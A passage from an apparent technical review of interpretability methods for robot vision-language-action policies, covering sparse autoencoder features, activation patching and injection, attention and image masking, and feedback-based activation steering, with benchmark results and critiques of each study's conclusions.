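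In a more practical test, the researchers told the robot to pick up one object and used an edit at the noun in the instruction to redirect it to a second object. They chose the features or blocks in one set of scenes, then kept them fixed while running the policy in new scenes. In 60 trials per method, the robot put the second object in the basket 56 times with blocks (93.3%) and 45 times with SAE features (75.0%). It went for the second object in all 60 trials with blocks and in 53 with SAE features. The gap was largest when the edit replaced a towel with a computer mouse, where blocks succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and SAE features in 4.

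The advantage was smaller when the researchers looked only at the first predicted movement, and at one site it reversed. They measured how much of the effect of replacing the full activations the selected units could reproduce in new situations:

| Where the edit was made | Blocks needed | Effect reproduced | SAE features needed | Effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction, layer 3 | 2.2 | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
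| Image positions, layer 7 | 20.4 | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Position that feeds the action, layer 23 | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

An edit that uses fewer blocks can still involve more directions. At the image positions, 20.4 blocks contain about 61 directions, compared with 36 for the SAE. The SAE also carried over better to new situations. At layer 23, a single SAE feature worked nearly as well as a block, even though the edit there represents a position in space. Better training data may explain much of these SAEs' success, and one direction may be enough for a particular change even when the quantity being changed has several dimensions.

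The same paper tests a label without editing activations. One block in π0.5 seemed to represent recovery from a failed grasp. On hand-labelled recordings, it was active in 56 of 81 timesteps of recovery and none of 25 of successful grasps. The researchers searched DROID for moments when the block was strongly active, then fine-tuned a new policy that did not learn from the actions at those moments, about 1.4% of the total. If the label was right, the new policy should recover less readily.

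The researchers closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the policy took to reopen it. According to the paper's table, leaving the moments picked out by the label out of the training data raised the average from 3.1 seconds to 12.9. The average was 4.3 seconds after leaving out random moments and 5.7 after using an established method for tracing behaviour to training data. The paper's text instead gives an increase from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds, so the exact size of the effect is unclear, but both versions show slower recovery. The new policy succeeded in all 20 attempts without an induced failure. The label must have captured something about the behaviour, since it picked out the right training data. Testing whether the original policy uses that block to recover would require an edit during a failed grasp.

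### Features that anticipate the next scene

Because world-action models also predict how the scene will change, a label for one of their features may need to refer to the future. A feature that is active before a grasp could represent the current view of the object or the expected view of it in the gripper. Mai and colleagues trained SAEs on three VLAs and four world-action models and classified the features as memorised, reactive or predictive. Reactive features respond to the current situation across many episodes, while predictive features carry information about later states or actions.

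They used the four statistics of Swann and colleagues and added three, which measure how closely a feature's direction matches later activations, how long the feature stays active, and how well its strength predicts the next actions. They inspected about 45 features per model by hand and trained a classifier on the clearer cases. The table shows the classifier's results on LIBERO for features of the current visual input and, for models that have them, features of the model's predicted future.

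| Model | Current: memorised | Current: reactive | Current: predictive | Future: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 67.4% | 31.8% | 0.8% | – |
| π0.5 | 64.1% | 34.7% | 1.2% | – |
| X-VLA | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | – |
| Cosmos Policy | 83.7% | 13.6% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| FastWAM | 25.2% | 70.8% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 76.0% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 16.9% |
| LingBot-VA | 10.3% | 72.7% | 17.0% | 53.2% |

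LingBot-VA first predicts future images and then works out the actions that lead to them, so its high share of predictive features makes sense. Cosmos Policy predicts images and actions together and has far fewer predictive features. Mai and colleagues suggest that Cosmos Policy mixes information about the future with everything else in a way that an SAE cannot separate into single features. FastWAM and VLA-JEPA both predict the future only during training, yet their shares of predictive features differ considerably.

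The hand labels include only 18 predictive features, all from world-action models, so the classifier had no confirmed example from a VLA. VLAs also have no predicted future to examine, so the researchers could only compare their features with activations that occurred later in the rollout. Some of the difference between the two model families therefore comes from how the researchers measured it.

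The shares also depend heavily on the data. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark with two-armed robots, the same method classed 95.5% of π0.5's current features as memorised, compared with 64.1% on LIBERO. LingBot-VA's share was 70.3%, compared with 10.3% on LIBERO. LingBot-VA's LIBERO figures cover only the ten Long tasks, because no version of the model was available for the other suites, and a feature can more easily appear in most episodes when there are fewer tasks. The model's predictive share was more stable, at 18.2% of current features and 27.1% of future ones.

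To test whether predictive features are related to behaviour, Mai and colleagues predicted the outcome of each episode from SAE statistics, with and without those of the predictive features. Including them raised the AUROC for success by 0.060 for features of the predicted future, but lowered it by 0.028 for features of the current input. They also helped to predict how far the robot would move the wrong objects, except that those from the action part of the models made the prediction much worse. The researchers treat this as an association because they did not edit any of these features while a robot was running. One could remove the predictive features from LingBot-VA during a rollout, along with equally strong reactive ones, and measure whether the robot begins to disturb more of the objects around its target.

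## Copying activations between runs without a target token

Removing an SAE feature tests only what the SAE's dictionary captured. Activation patching doesn't need a dictionary, because researchers copy all the activations at a chosen location from one run into another and measure how the output changes.

In a language model, the measure is usually the difference between two tokens' scores. Suppose a researcher gives a model "The capital of France is" and then "The capital of Italy is". In the France run, "Paris" scores 9 and "Rome" 4, a difference of 5. In the Italy run, the scores are 3 and 8, a difference of −5. The researcher then runs the Italy prompt again, but at one layer replaces the activations at the country's name with those from the France run. If the difference D rises to 3, the patch has moved the model 80% of the way from one answer to the other:

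share recovered = (D_patched − D_Italy)/(D_France − D_Italy) = (3 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.8.

The researcher can repeat this for every layer and position to map where the model holds the information about the country. Each test takes one forward pass, and subtracting one score from the other cancels any change that raises both.

### Choices before patching a robot policy

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 output no tokens to subtract, so researchers need another way to compare actions. If a_A and a_B are the actions from the two unpatched runs, the closest equivalent is

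share recovered = (a_patched − a_B)·(a_A − a_B)/‖a_A − a_B‖².

The patch's score is 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it reproduces the action from run A. The score depends on how the researcher weighs centimetres of movement against degrees of rotation and gripper commands. Published studies use other measures, such as the angle between two action vectors, the velocity of the hand or the training loss, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

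As the UR10e trials showed, researchers who patch the last layers of a flow-matching expert also have to reuse the recorded run's starting noise.

Researchers must also choose which of π0.5's ten flow-matching steps to patch. Activations from the ninth step correspond to a nearly finished action and fit poorly in a run where the action is still mostly noise, so it is natural to copy activations from each step into the same step of the other run. Patching only one step has a small direct effect, since each step moves the action by a tenth of the predicted velocity, and later steps may undo that effect.

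The effect of a patch also depends on which network the researcher patches. A patch early in the backbone changes the expert's input, but the later layers still process the current image. A patch at the end of the expert overrides nearly everything the policy has computed from that image.

Two rollouts rarely have the same length. Grant and colleagues matched their activations by step number and let the policy continue unmodified if the recording ran out, which happened in fewer than 5% of their cross-task episodes. When the two instructions had different numbers of tokens, they overwrote activations only at the 50 action positions, which always correspond between runs.

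### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during a successful rollout of task A. They then placed the policy in the scene for task B, usually with B's instruction, and overwrote its activations at every timestep t:

h_B(t) ← h_A(t).

Activation injection repeats patching through a whole rollout. In π0.5, the injection replaced the output of the expert's last two layers, 16 and 17, at all 50 action positions. The researchers reasoned that a policy with a concept of the task would carry it out in the new scene, while a policy that replays coordinates would repeat its old path.

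To decide which task the robot followed, they compared its action at each step with the actions from the two original rollouts:

Δ = cos(a_injected, a_A) − cos(a_injected, a_B).

A positive Δ means the action points more toward task A. The headline override rate excludes near-ties, where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The table gives this rate, the rate with near-ties included, and the share of rollouts in which the robot still completed task B. Unless marked otherwise in the table, the rates are based on the action's direction.

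| Model | Episodes | Override without near-ties | Override with near-ties | Task B completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% (52.8% by hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (by hand velocity) | 0.0% |

Injection nearly always stopped the robot from completing task B. For some models, whether the robot followed task A instead is much less certain than the headline rates suggest.

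For X-VLA, 60.0% of the steps are near-ties, so the 99.8% applies only to the other 40%. One possible reason is its action format. X-VLA can output absolute positions on LIBERO, and the vectors to two different places on a table can point in nearly the same direction. If Grant and colleagues' version outputs absolute positions, cosine similarity distinguishes its actions poorly.

GR00T's rate falls from 57.0% to 6.7% when measured by hand velocity instead of action direction. The two figures also differ in how they treat near-ties and in the number of episodes, since only 180 of the 270 had saved trajectories. These differences can't explain the whole gap, because the rate would be only about 39% even if all 90 missing episodes had followed task A by hand velocity and near-ties were excluded.

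Part of the reason may be that the action vector includes the gripper command. If one action moves the hand 0.1 to the left, another moves it 0.1 to the right, and both have a gripper command of 1, their cosine similarity is 0.98. A similarity measure based on the whole vector can therefore depend more on whether the timing of the grasp matches than on whether the hand goes to the same place.

For π0.5, the hand's path mostly supports the headline figure. Grant and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two paths while allowing for differences in timing. The hand's path was closer to task A's in 90.7% of 270 episodes on Goal and 86.4% of 44 on Spatial, but only 45.8% of 24 on Long. They attribute the lower share on Long to injected rollouts that ended early.

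### Random vectors and shuffled steps

Overwriting two layers might push a policy into some familiar movement regardless of what the new activations contain. To test this, Grant and colleagues replaced the recorded activations of π0.5 with random vectors of the same length. The actions were closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about the rate expected by chance. Random vectors also lowered success on task B from 95% to 30% on Goal and from 92% to 0% on Object, but they didn't make the robot follow task A.

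The recorded activations were unusual for the scene. At layer 16, only 0.4% of them fell within the range that covers 95% of activations from ordinary rollouts of other tasks. The random vectors were at least as unusual, so being unusual can't explain the override.

A test with shuffled steps is harder to reconcile with the idea of a stored program. When the researchers injected the activations from task A's steps in random order, the override rate on π0.5 fell only from 100% to 87.0%, with 54 episodes per condition. A robot performing a task's steps in random order isn't carrying out that task. The score probably stays high because task A's actions tend to share a direction, such as toward one side of the table. So a high override rate shows that the injected activations determined the actions, but not that the robot followed a coherent plan.

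### Moving the object on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e arm, this time reusing the recorded noise. The two tasks were putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the stacking activations under the plush-toy instruction, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 attempts. When they injected the plush-toy activations under the stacking instruction, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 attempts, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but couldn't grasp it. Injecting random vectors of the same length made the arm do the task that wasn't instructed in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 attempts.

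They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper, usually on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Without injection, the policy reached for the object in its new position.

### Is the policy replaying coordinates?

Grant and colleagues conclude from these results that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", which the scene selects and the expert carries out. They say this is why such policies often fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres.

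The experiments don't establish this, because replaying the activations may just replay the old actions. When the expert's last layer is overwritten at every step and the recorded noise is reused, π0.5 repeats the recorded action exactly, whatever the cameras show. A policy that always finds objects by sight would give the same result, because the copied activations would overwrite its response to the image. The results of the 50 attempts with displaced objects are what we would expect from playing back a recording.

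The word "coordinates" also overstates the evidence. In simulation, π0.5 outputs changes in position, so an arm that starts from the same pose and repeats the same changes reaches the same place, even though no command contains that place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the test that would separate absolute coordinates from relative ones, which is to move the whole scene.

They also mixed the recorded activations h_A with the current activations h_B, as α·h_A + (1 − α)·h_B, instead of replacing h_B completely. π0.5 followed task A in 4 of 35 episodes with α = 0.25 and in 34 of 35 with α = 0.5. They interpret this as a gradual bias of the expert's trajectory, but simple mixing of two actions could produce the same pattern. They mixed at two consecutive layers, so the recording's share compounds. If we ignore what layer 17 itself contributes, the recording's final share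 is 1 − 0.75² = 44% with α = 0.25 and 75% with α = 0.5. The policy switches to task A between these two shares, where the recording starts to outweigh the current activations.

Fine-tuning π0.5 on a tenth of the data didn't change the override rate, which stayed at 54 of 54 episodes. Playback predicts this too, since overwriting the last layers works the same way however the policy was trained.

Tests without injection give better evidence for the claim. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark on which π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when objects were moved. The drop shows that the policy depends on familiar positions, but it doesn't identify the internal process responsible. On the UR10e, though, the unmodified policy reached for objects 10 to 15 cm from their recorded positions, so it doesn't always go to a fixed place.

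An experiment could separate the explanations by injecting activations for only one chunk, or at an early layer of the expert, so that later layers can still use the image. It could also start the arm from a different pose. If the activations specify a destination, the arm should still reach it. If they specify only movements, the arm should miss by the difference between the two starting poses.

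### Backbone and expert

Grant and colleagues injected activations separately into SmolVLA's expert and backbone. The robot followed task A in 78.6% of episodes when they patched the expert and in 25.6% when they patched the backbone, for an overall rate of 52.1%. Patching the expert made the arm reach for the wrong place, while patching the backbone mostly made it stall until time ran out.

SmolVLA's rates aren't directly comparable with those of π0.5. As in the SAE tests, the researchers could replace only the feed-forward part's contribution, so much of the current activation survived. They also assigned every episode to one task or the other, with no category for ties, so an arm moving aimlessly would count as following task A about half the time.

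They take the difference as a sign that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the motion. Stalling is weak evidence for this, since a damaged backbone could also make the robot stall. Patching the backbone when the policy has no useful instruction is a better test, because the robot can succeed only if the patch supplies the goal.

In one version, Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction and injected backbone activations from runs with the correct one. Success rose from 6% to 80% on the Goal suite and from 22% to 70% on Object. On Spatial it rose from 62% to 78%, which could be chance with 50 rollouts. With a similar injection, OpenVLA-OFT's success was between 13% and 15% on every suite. They describe this as a small recovery, but on Object the injection itself caused most of the failures, since the policy succeeds there 96% of the time with an empty instruction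 and no injection.

A more selective version changed activations only at the instruction's positions. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, then patched in the average activations those positions have under the real instruction. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 rollouts with the filler alone, 137 with the patch and 139 with the real instruction. For SmolVLA, the figures were 0, 44 and 46 out of 50. Patches taken from a different task had almost no effect.

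The patch worked at layers 2 and 5, early in π0.5's backbone, after a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed. The later layers could then combine the restored goal with the current image, so the patch can't have been replaying old actions. The result shows that these positions carry enough information to select the task. However, the researchers computed the patch in the same scene where they tested it, and they tested it only without a competing instruction.

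### Patching the effect of single words

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports patching π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 without running a robot. The researchers sampled 10,000 timesteps from demonstrations of the LIBERO-Long tasks and changed the instructions in five ways. They substituted synonyms, used more general terms ("microwave" became "kitchen appliance"), reversed directions ("left" became "right"), named an object that wasn't in the scene, or left the instruction empty.

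For their measure M, they used the flow-matching loss that the expert was trained to minimise. At one layer of the expert, they took the activation from the run with the changed instruction and replaced it with the one from the original:

effect = M(original activation patched in) − M(changed instruction).

If restoring the original activation lowers the loss, the effect is negative, and the layer carried information that brings the prediction closer to the demonstration.

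This requires a separate forward pass for every layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient ∇M, which shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each activation, and the estimate extends this response in a straight line:

effect ≈ (h_original − h_changed)·∇M.

A linear estimate can be badly wrong when the activation changes a lot. Suppose the loss depends on a single activation h as M = (h − 1)², and h is 0 with the changed instruction. The loss is then 1 and its gradient is −2. If h was 0.5 with the original instruction, patching in that value changes the loss by −0.75, and the linear estimate of −1 is reasonable. If h was 3, patching raises the loss by 3, but the estimate is −6, which has the wrong sign.

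On GR00T N1.7, attribution patching estimates closely matched the effects measured by activation patching, with a correlation of 0.95. On π0.5, the correlation was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst mismatches were at four of π0.5's layers, where attribution patching gave effects close to zero or slightly positive, while activation patching gave clearly negative ones, down to about −0.35. Attribution patching takes less compute, but researchers can't rely on it for a new policy until they have compared it with activation patching on that policy.

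With attribution patching, reversing directions had the largest effect on both models, mainly at layer 1 of π0.5's expert and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T's. Changing a verb affected π0.5 slightly more than changing a noun, while changing a noun had the larger effect on GR00T. Naming an absent object affected GR00T little more than using a synonym. This agrees with the action lens of Jiang and colleagues, in which absent objects also changed the estimates least. Attribution patching works poorly on π0.5, so the details for that model are less certain than for GR00T.

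GR00T's effects were concentrated in roughly the first third of its 32 expert layers and alternated from layer to layer. This pattern matches the architecture, in which the expert reads the backbone only at every other layer and the words only at every fourth. The researchers treat the link as a hypothesis because the two models differ in many other ways.

They also measured how much each change altered the overall arrangement of GR00T's activations. Reversing a direction had a large effect on the loss but barely altered this arrangement. As in the two-number SAE example, activations can be similar overall but still lead to different movements.

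The sizes of the effects are more informative than their signs, which are hard to interpret. By the study's formula, a negative effect means the changed instruction made the prediction worse, but the discussion of late layers treats negative values as a sign that the change helped.

The loss also can't show whether a policy understood the changed words, because it always compares the prediction with the original demonstration. If "left plate" becomes "right plate", a policy that follows the new instruction gets a higher loss than one that ignores the change. With a synonym, the correct action stays the same, so a high loss would be a failure. The loss may also understate the role of language, because the expert receives a blend of noise and the demonstrated action, which already contains part of the answer. The researchers suggest rollouts, or new target actions for the changed instructions,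 as the next step.

### Attention maps and blocked attention

Attention maps are a common way to show which parts of an image a policy uses. They plot how strongly the action positions attend to each image patch. In *VLA-Trace*'s results on the LIBERO-Long tasks, the patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object in 96.0% of steps for OpenVLA and 63.5% for π0.5.

An image patch can have a large attention weight without affecting the action, because its contribution is the weight multiplied by its value. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0 contributes nothing, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10 contributes 1. Later layers may also not use the information an earlier layer collected.

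*VLA-Trace* therefore blocked attention between groups of positions in all layers and ran the robot. The table shows success rates in percent, each from 200 rollouts.

| Model | Blocked attention | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Action to images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Action to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
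| π0.5 | Between images and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | Between images and text, and action to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | Action to images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA | Action to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On three suites, π0.5 hardly needed direct access to the text while generating actions. It could still use the instruction, because image positions in its backbone can attend to the words and pass the goal on to the action expert. When image positions were blocked from attending to the words, success on the Goal suite fell to 11.5%.

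Blocking attention can also hurt performance in ways other than removing information. On Long, blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success to 0%. Blocking the expert's access to the text as well brought it back to 71.5%, so the expert did better with no text than with text that hadn't been combined with the images. With both routes blocked, the instruction can't reach the expert, and the four suites rank in the same order as in Grant and colleagues' tests with an empty prompt.

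OpenVLA's total failure without text is similarly ambiguous, because the test blocked the whole prompt, including the fixed question around the instruction. On π0.5, blocking all text positions reduced performance by 13.8 points on average, while blocking only the instruction's words reduced it by 1.3, so positions that hold formatting can matter more than those that hold the instruction.

### Hiding parts of the image

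Researchers can also test the image directly by hiding parts of it and measuring the change in the action. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, call their version the Interventional Significance Score. For each recorded image, they generated 100 random masks and replaced the hidden patches with a blurred copy. If a is the action for the full image, a_k is the action under mask k, and m is 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a hidden one, the score of patch i is

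S_i = Σ (1 − m_ik)·‖a_k − a‖² / (N·(1 − p)), summed over the N masks,

where p is the probability that a patch stays visible. The score is the average change in the action when that patch is hidden. Every mask hides other patches too, so the scores are useful for ranking patches but don't isolate the effect of each one.

One study tested π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks and calculated the share of the top 10% of patches that lay in the background. Success rates tended to be lower on tasks where this share was higher, with a correlation of −0.77. This doesn't show that relying on the background causes failure, because 23 of the tasks were absent from training, and unfamiliarity could both lower success and change which patches matter. The study also tried five cutoffs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation.

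A test on 1,000 episodes with altered backgrounds compared the score with attention maps by measuring how strongly changes in each correlated with changes in the action. The correlations were 0.78 for the score and 0.64 for attention when texture changed, 0.64 and 0.49 when shape changed, and 0.72 and 0.56 when small patches changed. The test favors the score, which is itself calculated from changes in the action. Still, attention was a weaker indicator of what affects the action in all three cases.

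The score has the same problems as other comparisons of actions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the policy has one main way to act in each situation. If the policy could pass a bottle on either side, a mask that only made it switch sides would produce a large score. With flow matching, different noise can also change the action. *ActGaze* (2026) describes a masking test that avoids this by keeping the noise, the flow-matching step and the target velocity the same for the full and masked images. The paper also warns that the test's score is not a physical causal effect, and that other regions or cameras may make up for a hidden one.

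Scoring one image with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a normal prediction. This is too slow to use while a robot is moving, but much faster than running many rollouts.

*VLA-Trace* ran rollouts with parts of every camera image hidden. Painting over the target objects in the background colour lowered average success by 76.5 points for π0.5 and 60.3 for OpenVLA-OFT. For OpenVLA, hiding the objects lowered success by 47.8 points, while hiding the whole robot lowered it by 69.4. The attention maps didn't show this difference between the models. The overlap between the most-attended patches and the target objects was low for both OpenVLA (0.15) and π0.5 (0.14), on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

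Hiding the robot's own body is more informative than hiding its target, since a robot that can't see its target can be expected to fail. OpenVLA receives no joint readings, so the camera image is its only information about where its arm is. For π0.5, hiding the gripper hurt performance far more than hiding the rest of the arm, which suggests that it relies on seeing where the gripper is relative to the object. Painting over a region also makes the image unlike anything in the training data. The team tried black and mosaic fillings too, but a natural-looking filling would be a fairer test.

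## Steering motion through internal activations

To steer a language model, a researcher can add a fixed vector to its activations, read one short reply and adjust the vector's strength. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a single combination of layer and strength on a robot takes many calls to the policy, so trying every combination is impractical.

A fixed vector also works poorly on a robot because the right correction depends on the phase of the task. Steering the hand upward helps while the robot carries a mug over a bottle but interferes when the robot has to put the mug down. In an example from *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026), a constant edit made the robot lift a mug so high that the mug hit the top of the microwave it was supposed to go into. *Cue the Flow* (2026), which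 steers a flow-matching policy toward a chosen object, reports that constant steering strength can cause overshooting and unstable grasps when the task needs precise movement.

Steering also keeps changing the robot's camera input. After a few seconds, the camera may show the hand higher than in any demonstration, and a steering strength that worked at the start may now be too much. A language model also receives its own steered words as input, but an odd word rarely stops it from finishing the sentence.

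### The smallest change that moves a probe's reading

Buurmeijer and colleagues built a controller that computes a new edit on every forward pass. It uses the reading of their linear probe, ξ̂ = W·x + b, where x is the layer's average activation. The researcher chooses a target interval from ξ_min to ξ_max, and the controller adds

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂)·W/‖W‖² if the reading is too high,

u = (ξ_min − ξ̂)·W/‖W‖² if it is too low,

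u = 0 if it is inside the interval.

This is the smallest edit that brings the reading to the edge of the interval. Adding u changes the reading by W·u, so any part of u at right angles to W would make the edit larger without changing the reading. The controller adds the same u to every position, which is also the smallest change that shifts the average by u.

Suppose the probe predicts how many centimetres the robot will lift an object, with W = (3, 4) and b = 0, and the limit is 10 cm. If x is (2, 3), the reading is 3·2 + 4·3 = 18. ‖W‖² is 25, so

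u = (10 − 18)/25·(3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28).

The new vector is (1.04, 1.72), and its reading is 3.12 + 6.88 = 10. If the reading had been 8, the controller would have done nothing. Adding a fixed vector that lowers every reading by 8 would also turn 18 into 10, but it would turn 8 into 0 and 25 into 17, which is still above the limit.

The formula guarantees only the probe's reading. To test whether the robot's behaviour also changes, Buurmeijer and colleagues ran π0.5 on LIBERO and on a physical arm with the DROID setup. On LIBERO-Spatial, they required the lift during transport to be either at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm, with 100 rollouts per method. The controller met each constraint much more often than the unmodified policy and kept task success high. Asking for the lift in the prompt had little effect. Value vectors, the method of Häon and colleagues, met the 10 cm maximum in about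 74% of rollouts and the 20 cm minimum in none.

The researchers also tried two methods that don't change the activations. Sampling up to 100 action chunks and picking the best one met either constraint less than 10% of the time and raised the median running time by 583%, compared with about 1% for the controller. Directly limiting the commands worked well enough that there is little need to edit activations for a simple height limit, although the 20 cm minimum needed a 4 cm safety margin.

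The controller is more useful for properties that are hard to express as a limit on commands, such as which part of an object the robot grasps. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers preferred, in 100 simulated attempts for the wine bottle and 50 physical attempts for each of the others.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Prompt | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
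| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

In the last two tasks, the unmodified policy picked each object about half the time, so the controller only had to shift a nearly even choice. An attempt counted as a success if the robot handled the chosen object, even if it didn't finish the task. Zero wrong choices in 50 attempts is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

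In the robot trials, the controller beat value vectors, an existing method that applies fixed edits in directions other than W. The trials didn't include a fixed edit along W, so they don't show how much of the controller's advantage comes from adjusting the edit as the robot moves.

### Setting the strength with feedback

Babu and colleagues kept the neurons of Häon and colleagues' method and changed how strongly to activate them. They selected ten feed-forward neurons in OpenVLA whose value vectors match the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". Their method, CTRL-STEER, measures the hand's height or speed at each step and computes the error e, the target minus the current value. A PID controller, a standard feedback rule in engineering, then sets the activation of all ten neurons to

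α(t) = 4.0·e(t) + 0.5·Σe + 1.0·(e(t) − e(t − 1)),

kept between 0 and 20. The first term responds to the current error, the second to error that persists and the third to how fast the error is changing.

This rule does not account for the phase of the task. When the robot lowers its hand to put down a mug, the height error grows, so the controller pushes harder when the hand has to come down. The rule also sets the same strength for all ten neurons, although the words used to find them include opposites.

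A second version replaces the rule with a small network that sets a separate strength for each neuron. Its inputs are the neurons' activations, their latest change, the previous strengths and the share of the episode that has passed. It learns by trial and error from the reward

r = r_steer + λ·r_task,

where r_steer is the current height or speed and r_task rewards completing the task. The researchers trained one such network per task, starting from the PID controller's output. Without that start, success in speed steering fell on all four LIBERO suites.

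The table averages their results over the four suites. The success rates apply to the height and speed experiments separately.

| Method | Height (cm) | Success | Speed (cm/s) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.2 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Fixed strength, 5 | 79.1 | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Fixed strength, 10 | 79.0 | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Fixed strength, 20 | 75.6 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |
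| PID controller | 79.1 | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 78.7 | 73.9% | 14.2 | 76.1% |

Steering at a high fixed strength ruins the policy. Both controllers avoid this, but they hardly change the motion. With the learned controller, the hand was on average half a centimetre lower than without steering and moved at the same speed. Babu and colleagues argue that averages hide the effect because the hand has to stay low and slow while grasping. But their other measures, such as the 95th percentile of height and the speed above 20 cm/s, also barely changed.

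The learned controller has a higher success rate, possibly because its reward includes task success. This lets it learn small corrections that help the robot finish the task, whether or not they raise the hand.

The evidence for steering is better on a second benchmark, where OpenVLA did simulated pick-and-place tasks based on BridgeData V2. The learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed steering strength of 20 gave 25.2 cm/s but only 14.9% success. On X-VLA, the learned controller more than doubled the height above a threshold, summed over the whole attempt, without reducing success. But the average height didn't rise, and the sum also grows when an attempt takes longer.

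The learned controller never directly receives the hand's position. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains a similar controller for teams of robots, but gives it information such as each robot's position, velocity and goal. That controller edits the policy's activations through a sparse autoencoder while the policy's weights stay fixed. A controller for a VLA could similarly be given the hand's position and the stage of the task, so that it could learn to stop pushing upward before the robot puts something down.

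### Keeping the directions that go with success

Most steering methods push activations along one direction. The method in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* instead scales many directions by different amounts. It needs successful and failed rollouts of the same task. For each group, the researchers measure how much the action expert's activations vary in every direction and turn the variance v into a weight

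μ = v/(v + 1/a²),

where a is a setting called the aperture. With a = 1, a variance of 9 gives a weight of 0.9 and a variance of 0.25 gives 0.2. The matrix that applies these weights is called a conceptor.

COAST then combines the two conceptors to keep what varies in successes but not in failures. If a direction has the weight s in the first conceptor and f in the second, its combined weight is

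c = 1/(1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1).

For s = 0.9, c is 0.73 when f = 0.2 and 0.10 when f = 0.9. While the robot runs, COAST multiplies the activation in that direction by 1 − β + β·c. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 0.97 in the first case and 0.91 in the second.

No factor is greater than 1, so COAST never amplifies anything. It shrinks most of the activation by nearly a tenth and spares about 1% of the directions. COAST subtracts each group's average before measuring the variance, so it doesn't use the difference between the average success and the average failure, which is all that a simple steering vector uses.

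In π0.5, COAST acts on one layer of the action expert at all ten flow-matching steps. The global version uses the same matrix at every step, while the per-step version fits a separate matrix to each step's activations because they change during denoising.

The table compares both versions against steering with a difference-of-means vector and steering through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). RoboCasa is a simulated benchmark of kitchen tasks, and Diffusion Policy is a robot policy without a vision-language backbone.

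| Policy and benchmark | Unmodified | Difference of averages | SAE | COAST, global | COAST, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 62% | 71% | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% | 71% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% | 46% |

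On a physical arm, COAST raised π0.5's success by about 40 percentage points on average over three tasks, with 15 trials each.

The largest gains come from partly trained models. Fully trained policies rarely fail on LIBERO, so the researchers used a version of π0.5 saved after 2,000 of 30,000 training steps. Gains on the fully trained RoboCasa models were 12 to 16 points. Lei and colleagues instead got enough failures from a fully trained π0.5 by changing the backgrounds or object positions in LIBERO. They kept 15 tasks on which the policy succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time. Steering with a classifier's weights raised the average success rate on these tasks from 44.4% to 66.2%.

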